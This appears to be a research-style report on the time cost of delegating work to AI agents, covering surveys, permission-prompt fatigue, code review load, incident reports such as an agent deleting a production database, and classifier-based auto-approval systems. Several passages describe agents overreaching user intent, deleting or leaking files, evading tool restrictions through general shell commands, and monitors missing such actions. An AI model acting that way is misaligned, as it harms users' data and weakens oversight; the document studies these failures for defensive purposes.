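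The interviews also suggest that the time AI saves often goes to extra output and sometimes to personal time, neither of which leaves more time for checking. Among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% benefited employees directly and only 1% gave them more rest. One executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week they saved because they wanted to spend them walking their dogs.

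Some companies do consider the later overhead. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but dropped the idea after working out the costs. Law firms have also begun having junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so that the juniors still develop the judgement they once gained by writing drafts.

Skipping checks can lead to more repair work later. Blockworks relays a report that coding agents at Meta caused a 40% increase in major technical and security incidents, and that programmers spent 70% more time dealing with problems in the code. These figures are second-hand, and they don't show that each change became riskier, because the amount of code may have grown by more than 40%.

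### Less overhead per task, more in total

None of these records follows a task from the request to the accepted result, so they don't directly measure whether the overhead of a single delegation has fallen. It probably has at Anthropic. If an engineer used to spend 30 hours a week on ten changes, each took three hours. With 51 changes in the same 30 hours, each gets about 35 minutes for the request, the check and any corrections. Part of the reduction may be because some changes are smaller than before. The rest could come from better agents, better tools or less reading, and the records don't show how much each contributed.

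The total overhead of delegating has probably grown, because people delegate so much more. Part of it has moved from individual tasks to running many agents, which involves sorting requests, maintaining tools and writing down context. Colleagues who receive the output have taken on another part.

A constant queue of finished work also makes skipping checks more tempting. In the earlier example, delegating an hour-long task took 29 minutes of the person's time with a check and seven without. If there is always another task to delegate, the 22 minutes saved are enough to delegate three more without checking, and an eight-hour day has room for 16 checked tasks or 68 unchecked ones. An employer who counts finished tasks will see a worker who skips checks as about four times as productive as one who doesn't, until the errors turn up.

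## What people say they keep and how they say they check

Usage logs leave out tasks that people never gave to an agent, and an employer's records seldom show why someone accepted a result without reading it. Researchers can ask about both in surveys and interviews. The answers are better evidence of why people keep tasks or skip checks than of how often they do.

### Motivation, difficulty, risk and trust

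Research on which tasks people want to delegate often starts from a framework that is older than today's agents. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that the choice depends on four factors:

- Motivation: whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or finds it important.
- Difficulty: how much effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task takes, and how well a person can do it.
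- Risk: how likely failure is, how much harm it would do and whether someone has to answer for it.
- Trust: whether the AI seems able to do the task, can explain itself and acts in the person's interests.

They tested the framework on 100 tasks, using two surveys of about 500 online workers in the US. In one survey, people imagined doing the task themselves, and in the other they imagined asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it. In both, people chose among a person working alone, a person with help from an AI, an AI with help from a person, and an AI working alone. The most common choice was a person with help from an AI. An AI working alone was not the average answer for any of the 100 tasks.

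Trust in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 for people's own tasks, which accounts for about 27% of the variation in their answers. People were less willing to delegate tasks that need social skills or creativity. Risk, motivation and the effort a task takes had no significant correlation once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests. The result for effort is surprising because long tasks are more attractive to delegate under the break-even calculation, although these people weren't using a tool and had no time to save by delegating.

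Motivation seems to matter for some tasks, though it had no clear effect across all of them. When people rated who should do a task, from 1 (a person alone) to 4 (an AI alone), reading bedtime stories to one's child averaged 1.8 and scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3, even though they thought the meeting was riskier and the AI about equally able at both. Only about five people rated each task, so these averages are rough.

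### Preferences for 45 everyday tasks

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked similar questions about agents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026). Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 tasks in nine areas of life, such as booking travel, managing subscriptions and keeping a journal. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area.

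The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI to do if it were able to do the whole task. They answered "the entire amount" in 15% of ratings, "none" in 16% and "a little" in 18%. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings averaged 2.4 for travel, almost the same for communication, 2.0 for work tasks and 1.5 for mental health.

The researchers then estimated how each of a person's other answers related to this preference, holding the rest constant.

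| Difference between two answers | Difference in how much people wanted to delegate (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| One point more trust in the AI agent | +0.47 |
| One point more wish for the AI to lead | +0.20 |
| Has used AI for the task before | +0.16 |
| One point more expected saving of money | +0.07 |
| One point more worry about a less fulfilling life | −0.08 |
| One point more concern about privacy | No reliable difference |

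In these figures, trust makes a difference of 1.9 points between the bottom and top of the five-point scale, and fulfilment only 0.3. We learn little from the result for wanting the AI to lead, because it is nearly the same preference in other words. People who have used AI for a task may want to use it more because it worked, or they may have tried it because they already disliked the task.

The survey can't show how often overhead makes people keep a task. The researchers asked people to rate how much money they expected to save, but not how much time. Freeing up time appeared only as a possible reason for wanting to delegate a lot or all of a task. People who wanted little or no automation could choose from eight reasons, including serious mistakes, data use and enjoyment, but the effort of explaining or checking was not among them. (The paper doesn't report how often people chose each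 reason.)

The same omission lets the survey roughly estimate how much people would keep even if delegating were almost no burden. If an AI "could do this task for you completely", most of that burden seems to disappear, yet people still wanted it to do little or nothing in 34% of ratings. This estimate may be too high, because some people probably expected to have to check the result. It may also be too low for the general public, since 62% of the sample had a positive attitude towards AI.

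People also said they would pay only a modest amount to be rid of a task. The median was $10 for a one-time service, and 29% of answers were $0. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, $10 is worth 20 minutes, so spending 20 minutes more than expected on instructing and checking the agent would cancel the benefit.

### Keeping the final say

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer the AI to do much of the work while a person keeps authority over important decisions. For example, one respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". People trusted a human-AI team more than an AI agent alone (3.4 versus 3.0 out of 5), but no more than a human worker.

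The written answers support this conclusion less strongly than the paper's emphasis suggests. Of 2,156 answers about how the AI should do the task, 48% asked it to carry out the task or produce the result, 66% asked for help or advice, and some asked for both. Only 9% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did. Others may have taken that for granted, since the researchers didn't ask about approval. They also asked this question only of people who wanted the AI to do at least a little.

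A few respondents asked for ways to check more quickly. One wanted page numbers and a link to the exact place in a document that the AI had used. The same person wanted an agent to show proof when it cancels a subscription.

### How Anthropic's engineers chose tasks in 2025

People who use agents every day talk about overhead much more. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Someone who used Claude in 59% of their work and could fully delegate 20% would still be closely involved in about two thirds of the work they did with Claude.

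Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* uses bands of 20 percentage points, so a person who could delegate nothing would give the same answer, 0–20%, as one who could delegate a fifth of their work. Respondents may also have understood "fully delegate" differently. Anthropic notes that it could mean no checking at all or light oversight.

Most of the engineers' rules for choosing tasks match the terms of the break-even calculation. They delegated work that was easy to check, and one singled out tasks "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They delegated self-contained tasks, which need less context, and throwaway code, where a missed error does little damage. One engineer said they probably wouldn't use Claude for a task of under ten minutes, a personal break-even length somewhat shorter than the 16 minutes in the worked example for a regular user.

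Another engineer said the "cold start problem" was probably the biggest obstacle. Claude lacked the engineer's knowledge of the team's code, and doing the task without Claude seemed better than spending time on a perfect prompt.

The engineers disagreed about whether to delegate work outside their expertise. Some did so because that work would take them longest to do by hand. Others preferred to delegate familiar work because they could judge the result. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and said that recognising the danger took experience.

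They mostly kept strategic thinking and design decisions that depend on knowledge of the organisation or on "taste". Overhead probably explains part of this too, since taste is hard to specify and to check.

Another 27% of the work they did with Claude was work nobody would otherwise have done, such as building a dashboard that would be nice to have. Delegating this work doesn't save the time of doing it by hand, so it is worthwhile only if the result is worth the time spent requesting and checking it.

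The respondents weren't anonymous and worked for the company that sells Claude, so they had reasons to exaggerate its usefulness. That makes the low share of fully delegated work more believable than the 50% productivity gain they reported.

### What has changed since then

The engineers said the boundary between the work they delegate and the work they keep was still changing. Between February and August 2025, design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of the company's Claude Code use. A year later, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and managing them had become work in its own right. Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic's hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise and implementation.

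The 0–20% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the company delegates now. The ten-minute rule has probably weakened too, because stored instructions reduce the cold start. Employees' preference for work that is easy to check should matter more than before, because their attention now limits how much agent output they can use.

More recent surveys don't show how far the share has moved, because they ask a different question. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the company began surveying its users in April 2026, partly because it couldn't see Claude's effects outside user sessions. In The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, about 9,700 users estimated the share of their tasks that AI could handle. A third put it between 30% and 60%, 14% between 60% and 90%, and 4% thought Claude could do their whole job. Half of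 users therefore said that AI could handle at least 30% of their tasks, which is less than the headline claims. These figures can't be compared with the engineers' 0–20%, because a task that AI could handle may still need a careful check.

Outside software, the employer often decides which tasks people keep. In Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, people said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. They described few layoffs but less hiring. A new employee may therefore never get to keep a task that a predecessor did by hand. Anthropic interviewed only its customers, so the study leaves out companies that considered the overhead and decided against using AI.

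### Reasons that cheaper delegation would not remove

If people didn't have to explain tasks to agents or check the results, doing a five-minute task themselves would no longer save time, but they would still have other reasons to keep some work.

Enjoyment is one reason people keep tasks, though it seems to be a weak one at Anthropic. An engineer there said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude. But the engineers also estimated that only 44% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed, so they were delegating a good deal of work they would have enjoyed or at least not minded. One missed getting absorbed in reorganising code by hand but was glad to give it up for the extra output. People might decide differently in their free time, when no employer is measuring their output.

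People sometimes keep a task in order to learn, even when they know the agent would do it well. Some Anthropic engineers occasionally work without Claude to stay sharp, and the law firms that have juniors review AI drafts with senior lawyers have a similar aim. One engineer worried less about losing the ability to write code than about losing the ability to supervise an AI that writes it. This reason to keep tasks becomes stronger as delegation gets easier, because people then have more work to supervise and less practice at doing it. But the benefit comes later, and the practice is easy to put off on a busy day.

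In Lubars and Tan's surveys, accountability had no significant correlation with how much people wanted to delegate, even though a person who must answer for an error has a reason to keep the task or check it carefully, even when handing it off is easy. Accountability may affect how people check more than whether they delegate. That would also fit the delegAgents experiment, where students used the assistant as much for deleting records as for reading them.

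The findings conflict most on privacy. Of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% would never give it access to email or other personal information. But in Wheeler and colleagues' analysis, people with greater privacy concerns didn't want to delegate less. This may be because the analysis held trust constant. People who fear for their data may say they don't trust the agent, and the effect of their fear would then appear as an effect of trust.

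But privacy alone can't determine which tasks people keep. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were equally concerned about privacy in personal finance and mental health, yet they wanted to delegate considerably more of their finances. Better design might also reduce privacy concerns, whereas lower overhead would not. For example, one practitioner felt more comfortable when the AI model ran on the company's own infrastructure.

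### What developers do with permission prompts

Developers who answer an agent's requests all day are less enthusiastic about having the final say than survey respondents who were asked about imaginary appointments and didn't have to approve anything. Researchers in Sweden, Australia and the Netherlands interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* between June and August 2026, then turned the recurring answers into a questionnaire that 115 practitioners completed. The 107 who had noticed permission prompts, or weren't sure whether they had, described how they handle them and could choose several answers.

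| How respondents handle permission prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Check the file that the request names | 32% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |
| Approve by default | 21% |

The interviews show how people become less careful. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another said clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster. A third, who still read the requests and approved them manually, called it exhausting.

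Most respondents look more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or raise its own privileges (77%) or when the request is unexpected (64%). This is a sensible way to save attention, but it works only if they notice that a request is unusual. Someone who clicks through familiar requests may miss the change, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment apparently did when a dangerous command replaced an ordinary one.

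Deadlines reduce checking further. One developer described having three hours to deliver and deciding not to read anything, but to have the agent generate the code, test it later and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought in a rush to finish. In the questionnaire, 42% said they sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. That answer combined the three causes, so it doesn't show how many people do this because of a deadline alone.

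The developer with three hours still ran a test, so time pressure reduced the checking but did not eliminate it. Security weaknesses can still get through, because code that contains them can pass a test.

The researchers conclude that if people approve requests because they are tired or running late, software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals will learn to permit actions the user never considered.

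More than two thirds of respondents also interrupt or redirect the agent when necessary, about half check the result once it has finished, and half set limits beforehand. Two fifths sometimes let it run with little monitoring. When asked what they wanted, 58% chose a lasting record of the agent's actions. Many might not read it routinely, given how often they skip the agent's reasoning, but it could still help them find out what went wrong.

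### Reviewing more code with less context

Reviews of finished code are under similar pressure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown longer. If there were 25% more pull requests and each were 20% longer, reviewers would have 50% more to read.

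Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. Most (58%) said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. More time would solve only part of this, because just 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. Developers acquire that context as they write code, but someone reviewing an agent's code may have to acquire it from the beginning, which leaves part of that work until the review.

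At 47% of respondents' organisations, AI agents review code that the same agents wrote. This can catch slips, but an agent that misunderstood the request may well misunderstand it again. In most organisations, agent review seems to be in addition to human review, since 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. That figure is a share of respondents, not of code, and in some of those reviews developers may only check that the tests pass.

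Respondents also disagreed about who is accountable for the outcome. If one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable and 14% the person who approved it. In the model of the worker and the employer, people check less when they lose less from an error. Everyone on a team may therefore have less reason to check if the team hasn't settled who is accountable.

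CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe they lack reviewers. But people without a review product to sell describe the same problem. Gergely reports that in early 2026 engineering directors began talking about the bottleneck moving from writing code to reviewing it. In *On to the Next Bottleneck*, Madrona's survey of product and engineering leaders, 57% named the wait for code review as a new bottleneck and 49% named unclear specifications. Madrona is a venture capital firm with its own interest in AI companies, but it doesn't obviously benefit from this answer.

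Few organisations could tell whether lighter review was doing harm. In the LeadDev survey, 22% tracked defects that reach users, while 30% tracked how much text their AI tools processed. Madrona found that 63% of its respondents relied mainly on anecdotes and team sentiment to judge AI's effects.

For work in general, the closest measure of checking is how much people edit AI output. *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, found that workers used 66% of outputs as they were or with minor revisions, and revised 27% more extensively. They left only 6% completely unchanged. People have presumably read at least the sentences they change, so wholly unread work may be uncommon. But light editing could mean either that the output was good or that the worker missed its faults, and Epoch AI warns that editing doesn't directly measure quality.

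### Where people's own accounts are weakest

People can usually describe the rule they follow, such as reading deletion requests carefully, but they don't know which errors they missed. A survey can therefore show how many people try to check, but not how well their checking works.

Some of the answers in *Let the Agent Do It?* also seem inconsistent. Of the 115 respondents, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, but 63% had doubted whether an agent was taking the actions it described, so at least 36% gave both answers. Similarly, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

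Skipping a check sounds careless, so people probably understate how often they do it. The researchers suspect that more than 34% have become less careful over time. Recruitment could bias the results in the opposite direction, since practitioners annoyed by permission prompts may be more likely to answer a survey about them. Answers about a whole organisation are even less reliable, because a manager who reports that developers review most of the code may be describing the policy rather than what developers do.

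Estimates of time need similar caution. The developers in METR's first experiment believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Someone who keeps a task because "it's quicker to do it myself" may also be wrong about the time, though the statement is still good evidence of why they kept the task.

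## Incident reports: what happened when checking was skipped or could not work

Incident reports can cover errors that survey respondents missed and so can't list. Each report starts with an error somebody eventually found, so it can show how the error got past the person who might have stopped it. Many of these reports concern coding agents, because their users often post logs and settings along with their complaints.

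### 290 reports about agents and users' files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent without permission prompts.) Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users publicly report faults in a program, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and a US government database of security flaws. The collection excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

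Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 describe attacks that somebody showed to be possible, and 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. The researchers classified the reports by analyzing 100 by hand, having an AI agent label all of them, and then reviewing its labels.

Among the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. Users noticed at once in 83% of the cases where this is known, but that was often too late. Where the reports show whether the user could recover, 40% of the cases involved some permanent loss.

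A report could have several causes. Zhong and colleagues found that the AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, limits of the software around the model to 218, and problems with the user's review to 105. In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do, so at least six reports involved both problems.

Approval prompts would not necessarily have prevented the damage in the 80 reports. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate prompts would have stopped about 11 of the 80 incidents. People may be more careful with their own files than the testers were, but turning off the prompts is still an incomplete explanation for the damage.

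Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. They support this partly with psychological research on decision fatigue, since the number of people who turned prompts off doesn't show why they did it. In one report that does show a motive, a user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

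### Prompts that don't show an action's effect

One of the study's examples of an opaque command is "python3 setup.py", which tells the computer to run whatever instructions are in a file called setup.py. The prompt shows only the command, so the person can't tell whether the file just creates an empty folder or also renames every photo on the computer.

To find out what the command does, the person has to read the file and any other files it runs. Checking a two-word command can therefore take many minutes, and reading the prompt carefully reveals no more than glancing at it.

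Software that screens commands by their text has the same problem. Many different commands can delete a file, so a rule that blocks the usual one leaves the others available. In 77 reports, a related gap contributed to the incident. The restrictions covered the agent's built-in tools but not the general commands it could run instead. Even if a user refused to let the agent read a file with one tool, it could still read the file another way.

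People can also be wrong about what a protection covers. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public reports about three coding agents. In 17 of them, a control existed and worked as designed, but the user couldn't see which actions it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project subfolder. The agent loaded those rules only when it opened a file with one particular tool. It edited files with other commands, so the rules never loaded, and a corrupted file reached the user's backups before the user noticed it days later.

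That user believed the software was applying their rules and had not decided to skip a check to save time. Only three of the 30 episodes involved a control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly.

Yan found no report in which the user noticed the problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the user noticed only after damage had occurred. The first result is weak evidence of how alert people are, because Yan selected episodes in which something had already gone wrong. Anyone who spotted a bad request and refused it would not appear.

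### The deleted course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases, and keeps a list of them in a "state file".

Grigorev describes what followed in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he told the agent to add the new site to the setup that already ran the course platform. The agent advised keeping them separate, but he overruled it. He had also left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the platform as if it didn't exist and began creating duplicates. Grigorev saw an unexpectedly long list of new resources and stopped the agent.

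He then delegated the clean-up. In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls telling the agent to leave the live platform alone, delete only the new resources and show him the list first. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive containing the old state file. He didn't notice the agent unpack the archive into the working folder, which meant the state file now listed the live platform.

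The agent then suggested running "terraform destroy" because it was simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. The command deleted the live system, including the database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared as well. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

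Grigorev told Rootly that he was running the agent without permission prompts. But a prompt showing the command, "terraform destroy", would probably have made no difference, because he saw the command and agreed with it. The command deletes whatever the state file lists, and the agent had replaced that file, so the same command would now delete different things.

Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline attributes the deletion to an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. If the list takes two minutes to read and a wrong deletion sets work back eight hours, reading every list saves time overall as long as it prevents more than one such deletion per 240 lists.

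The effort of checking therefore explains part of what happened. Grigorev had turned off the prompts, left the agent to run Terraform's plans and accepted a shortcut through a tedious job. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Grigorev wrote that he had over-relied on the agent and removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. Anthropic had not responded to Nolan's request for comment before the article appeared.

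The way permissions and backups were set up made the damage worse. The agent had access to the live platform, one state file covered everything, and the backups depended on the database they were meant to protect. With an independent backup, Grigorev's mistaken approval would have caused a much shorter interruption. Cleaning up one project would also have been far less likely to destroy the other if he had kept the two separate, as the agent advised.

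He also left out some of these protections to save money or effort, though they would have required it when he set up the system, not each time he delegated a task. He now reviews every Terraform plan, runs destructive commands himself and keeps backups outside the database. He still uses one cloud account for everything because he thinks separate accounts would be too much overhead for one person.

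These details come from Grigorev, who calls the incident his own fault. He had little reason to invent details that make him look careless, but he may remember the chain of errors as more orderly than it was.

### The report with invented sources

The second case involved chatbot-style tools rather than an agent, so it isn't evidence about permission prompts, but it does show how errors can get through a review of finished work. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the software and rules the department uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

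In August, a journalist sent the department a list of works in the report that seemed not to exist. Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the department, forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte. The journalist had listed two books whose supposed author had confirmed that she never wrote them. The report cited one of them on five pages. It also cited a real article under the wrong title. According to Fortune (2025), the report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, had alerted the press.

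Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to the Department of Finance that, shortly before delivery, its staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff pasted in the source list and draft citations for it to use. Asking a language model to "complete" a citation probably made matters worse, because it prompts the model to fill in missing details.

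Deloitte had trained its staff to review all AI output against the source materials. It told the Department of Finance in a letter that these staff had reviewed the output and corrected some but not all of the errors. Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive apologised to the client and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements can be true if the staff looked at the output less thoroughly than the firm required. Neither letter describes what the reviewers did or how long they spent.

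By late September, before the apology, Deloitte had completed a second review under its chief risk officer. The firm corrected the citations and the court summary, replaced the report, and maintained that the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded the return of the final payment of A$97,587, about 22% of the A$439,000 price reported in Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Fortune reported that Deloitte would pay a partial refund. In February 2026, the department replaced the report again with further corrections.

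The time needed for checking could have contributed to the errors. Formatting a citation by hand takes perhaps a minute, and confirming that the work exists and supports the claim takes at least as long, so delegating saves time only if the check is lighter than the one Deloitte's training called for. But a lighter check might have caught many of the errors. Staff already had the source list, and comparing 100 finished citations with it at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes. That is very little for a report at this price, and Deloitte did not blame a deadline or a lack of time in either of its letters.

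The documents better support unclear responsibility. The department had agreed to AI only for analyzing computer code, so it had no particular reason to look up the references. Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She also disputed Deloitte's claim to have told the department what caused the errors. The department was paying for expert assurance and expected Deloitte to have done the checking. An outside academic who knew the literature did part of the checking after publication.

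### What incident reports can establish

A well-documented incident proves that a failure is possible and can show how it happened. Other people can sometimes test the explanation. Yan confirmed three of the 30 mechanisms by reading the products' source code, and a maintainer of one of the products confirmed a fourth. But the evidence for most of the episodes is the user's account or someone else's reproduction of the problem.

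*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, separates actual harm from demonstrations that harm is possible. It counts the reported deletion of a live database by an agent from the software company Replit as actual harm. It counts an email attack that researchers carried out on Microsoft's Copilot as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

Incident reports can't show how often delegation goes wrong, because nobody knows how many sessions they come from. The 80 reports of auto-approved actions would be a rate of one in 1,000 if they came from 80,000 sessions, but one in a million if they came from 80 million. Comparing shares doesn't show whether turning off prompts adds risk, either. Auto-approved actions contributed to 28% of the 290 reports, and about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without prompts, but the reports cover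 13 products over two years, and people may turn off prompts mainly for tasks in which little can go wrong.

The counts of causes also depend on who writes the reports. People use GitHub issues to complain about a product, which may help explain why the software's limits appear twice as often as the user's review. The study may also undercount careless approvals, because a user who approved a bad command by reflex may omit or forget it, whereas an auto-approve setting is easier to establish. Companies also have an interest in how people explain a failure. After the Financial Times linked an interruption of Amazon's cloud service to an AI coding tool, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls instead.

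Failures that nobody notices don't get reported. In 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had noticed the failure, the user remained unaware, and those cases became public only because security researchers described them. A wrong figure in a forecast could go unnoticed for much longer than a deleted database, so incident collections probably underrepresent errors that are hard to notice.

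Incident reports also leave out unchecked work that turns out well. In the earlier worked example, skipping the check on an hour-long task saved 22 minutes, or about 37 hours over 100 tasks. To judge whether skipping the checks was a mistake, someone would have to subtract the time lost to all the errors from those 37 hours, but an incident report covers only one error.

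## Trials of ways to reduce overhead without losing the check

More permission prompts would probably have prevented few of these incidents. Companies and researchers are looking for less laborious ways to check agents. Some methods let software approve routine actions, while others ask people fewer or clearer questions or have a machine test the finished work. Other proposals add slightly more overhead to keep reviewers alert.

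### Software in the approver's place

Claude Code's auto mode reduces the work of checking an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the March version, in which routine actions such as reading files run without review and a second AI model decides whether riskier ones may run. That model receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't influence its decision.

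The second model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons at more length before deciding. When the model blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. With both passes, the system blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions but missed 17% of the overreaching ones.

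The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also found these actions in sessions where an employee had refused them or somebody had flagged them later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Software may find that kind harder to recognise too.

If one action in 1,000 overreaches, then in 10,000 actions the software would block about eight of the ten overreaching ones, along with 40 harmless ones. A person would need a good deal of time to sort out 40 false alarms, but here the agent usually tries another way. Much of the saving comes from handling false alarms with computing power instead of someone's attention.

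In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Users who rely on auto mode therefore have reason to state more precisely what they permit, which shifts some of their effort from checking back to specifying the task. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to clarify, so a user who forgot a requirement is more likely to discover this only at the end.

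The error rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that an early version missed 81% of unauthorised actions on tasks they had deliberately made ambiguous.

OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. A separate reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The working agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

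The sandbox provides much of the protection by limiting what an action can damage, without evaluating the action itself. OpenAI describes the reviewing agent as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that it doesn't widen those limits.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing agent denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. At a 0.9% denial rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 such requests, so nearly all of the seven denials could be requests that a user would have allowed. They may have been false alarms, or users may have been approving such requests without thinking. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the system does not guarantee security.

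### More pull requests to review

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. An update on 25 September extended this to every plan, according to *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a Taiwanese beginners' guide (timwei, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy rules still start in Manual mode.

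Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. These customers chose the mode and may already have been more productive. Auto mode reduces the time developers spend checking actions, but if it does cause the increase, it also gives their colleagues more finished work to review. A reviewer with ten hours a week has 30 minutes for each of 20 pull requests, but only 24 minutes for each of 25.

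Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, against 6.3% of those under manual approval, and auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity. But Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If its safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would cause serious harm in the same share of all sessions.

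### Habitual clicking and careful review

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, while the testers refused 13.6%. This is a good reason to switch to auto mode for someone who approves prompts by habit, but it is much weaker evidence for someone who reads each request carefully and knows the system the agent is working on.

In March, Anthropic wrote that switching from careful manual approval to auto mode was "arguably a regression", and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

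The experiments don't show that careful reviewers do better than software, either. When Yan's participants had to judge every action, they blocked 60% of those that went too far. With the best prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested, people refused 76% of malicious requests. Both figures are below 89%, but the tasks differed, and neither experiment involved professionals protecting their own systems.

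For high-stakes work, a person and the software can both review actions. Suppose the software catches 89% of dangerous actions and a careful person catches 60% of those it misses. Together they catch 95.6%. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught commands the software missed only about a third as often as commands it blocked. If the careful person's 60% falls to 20% for the same reason, the total is about 91%. Adding a person helps most when they know something the software doesn't, such as which of two databases customers are using.

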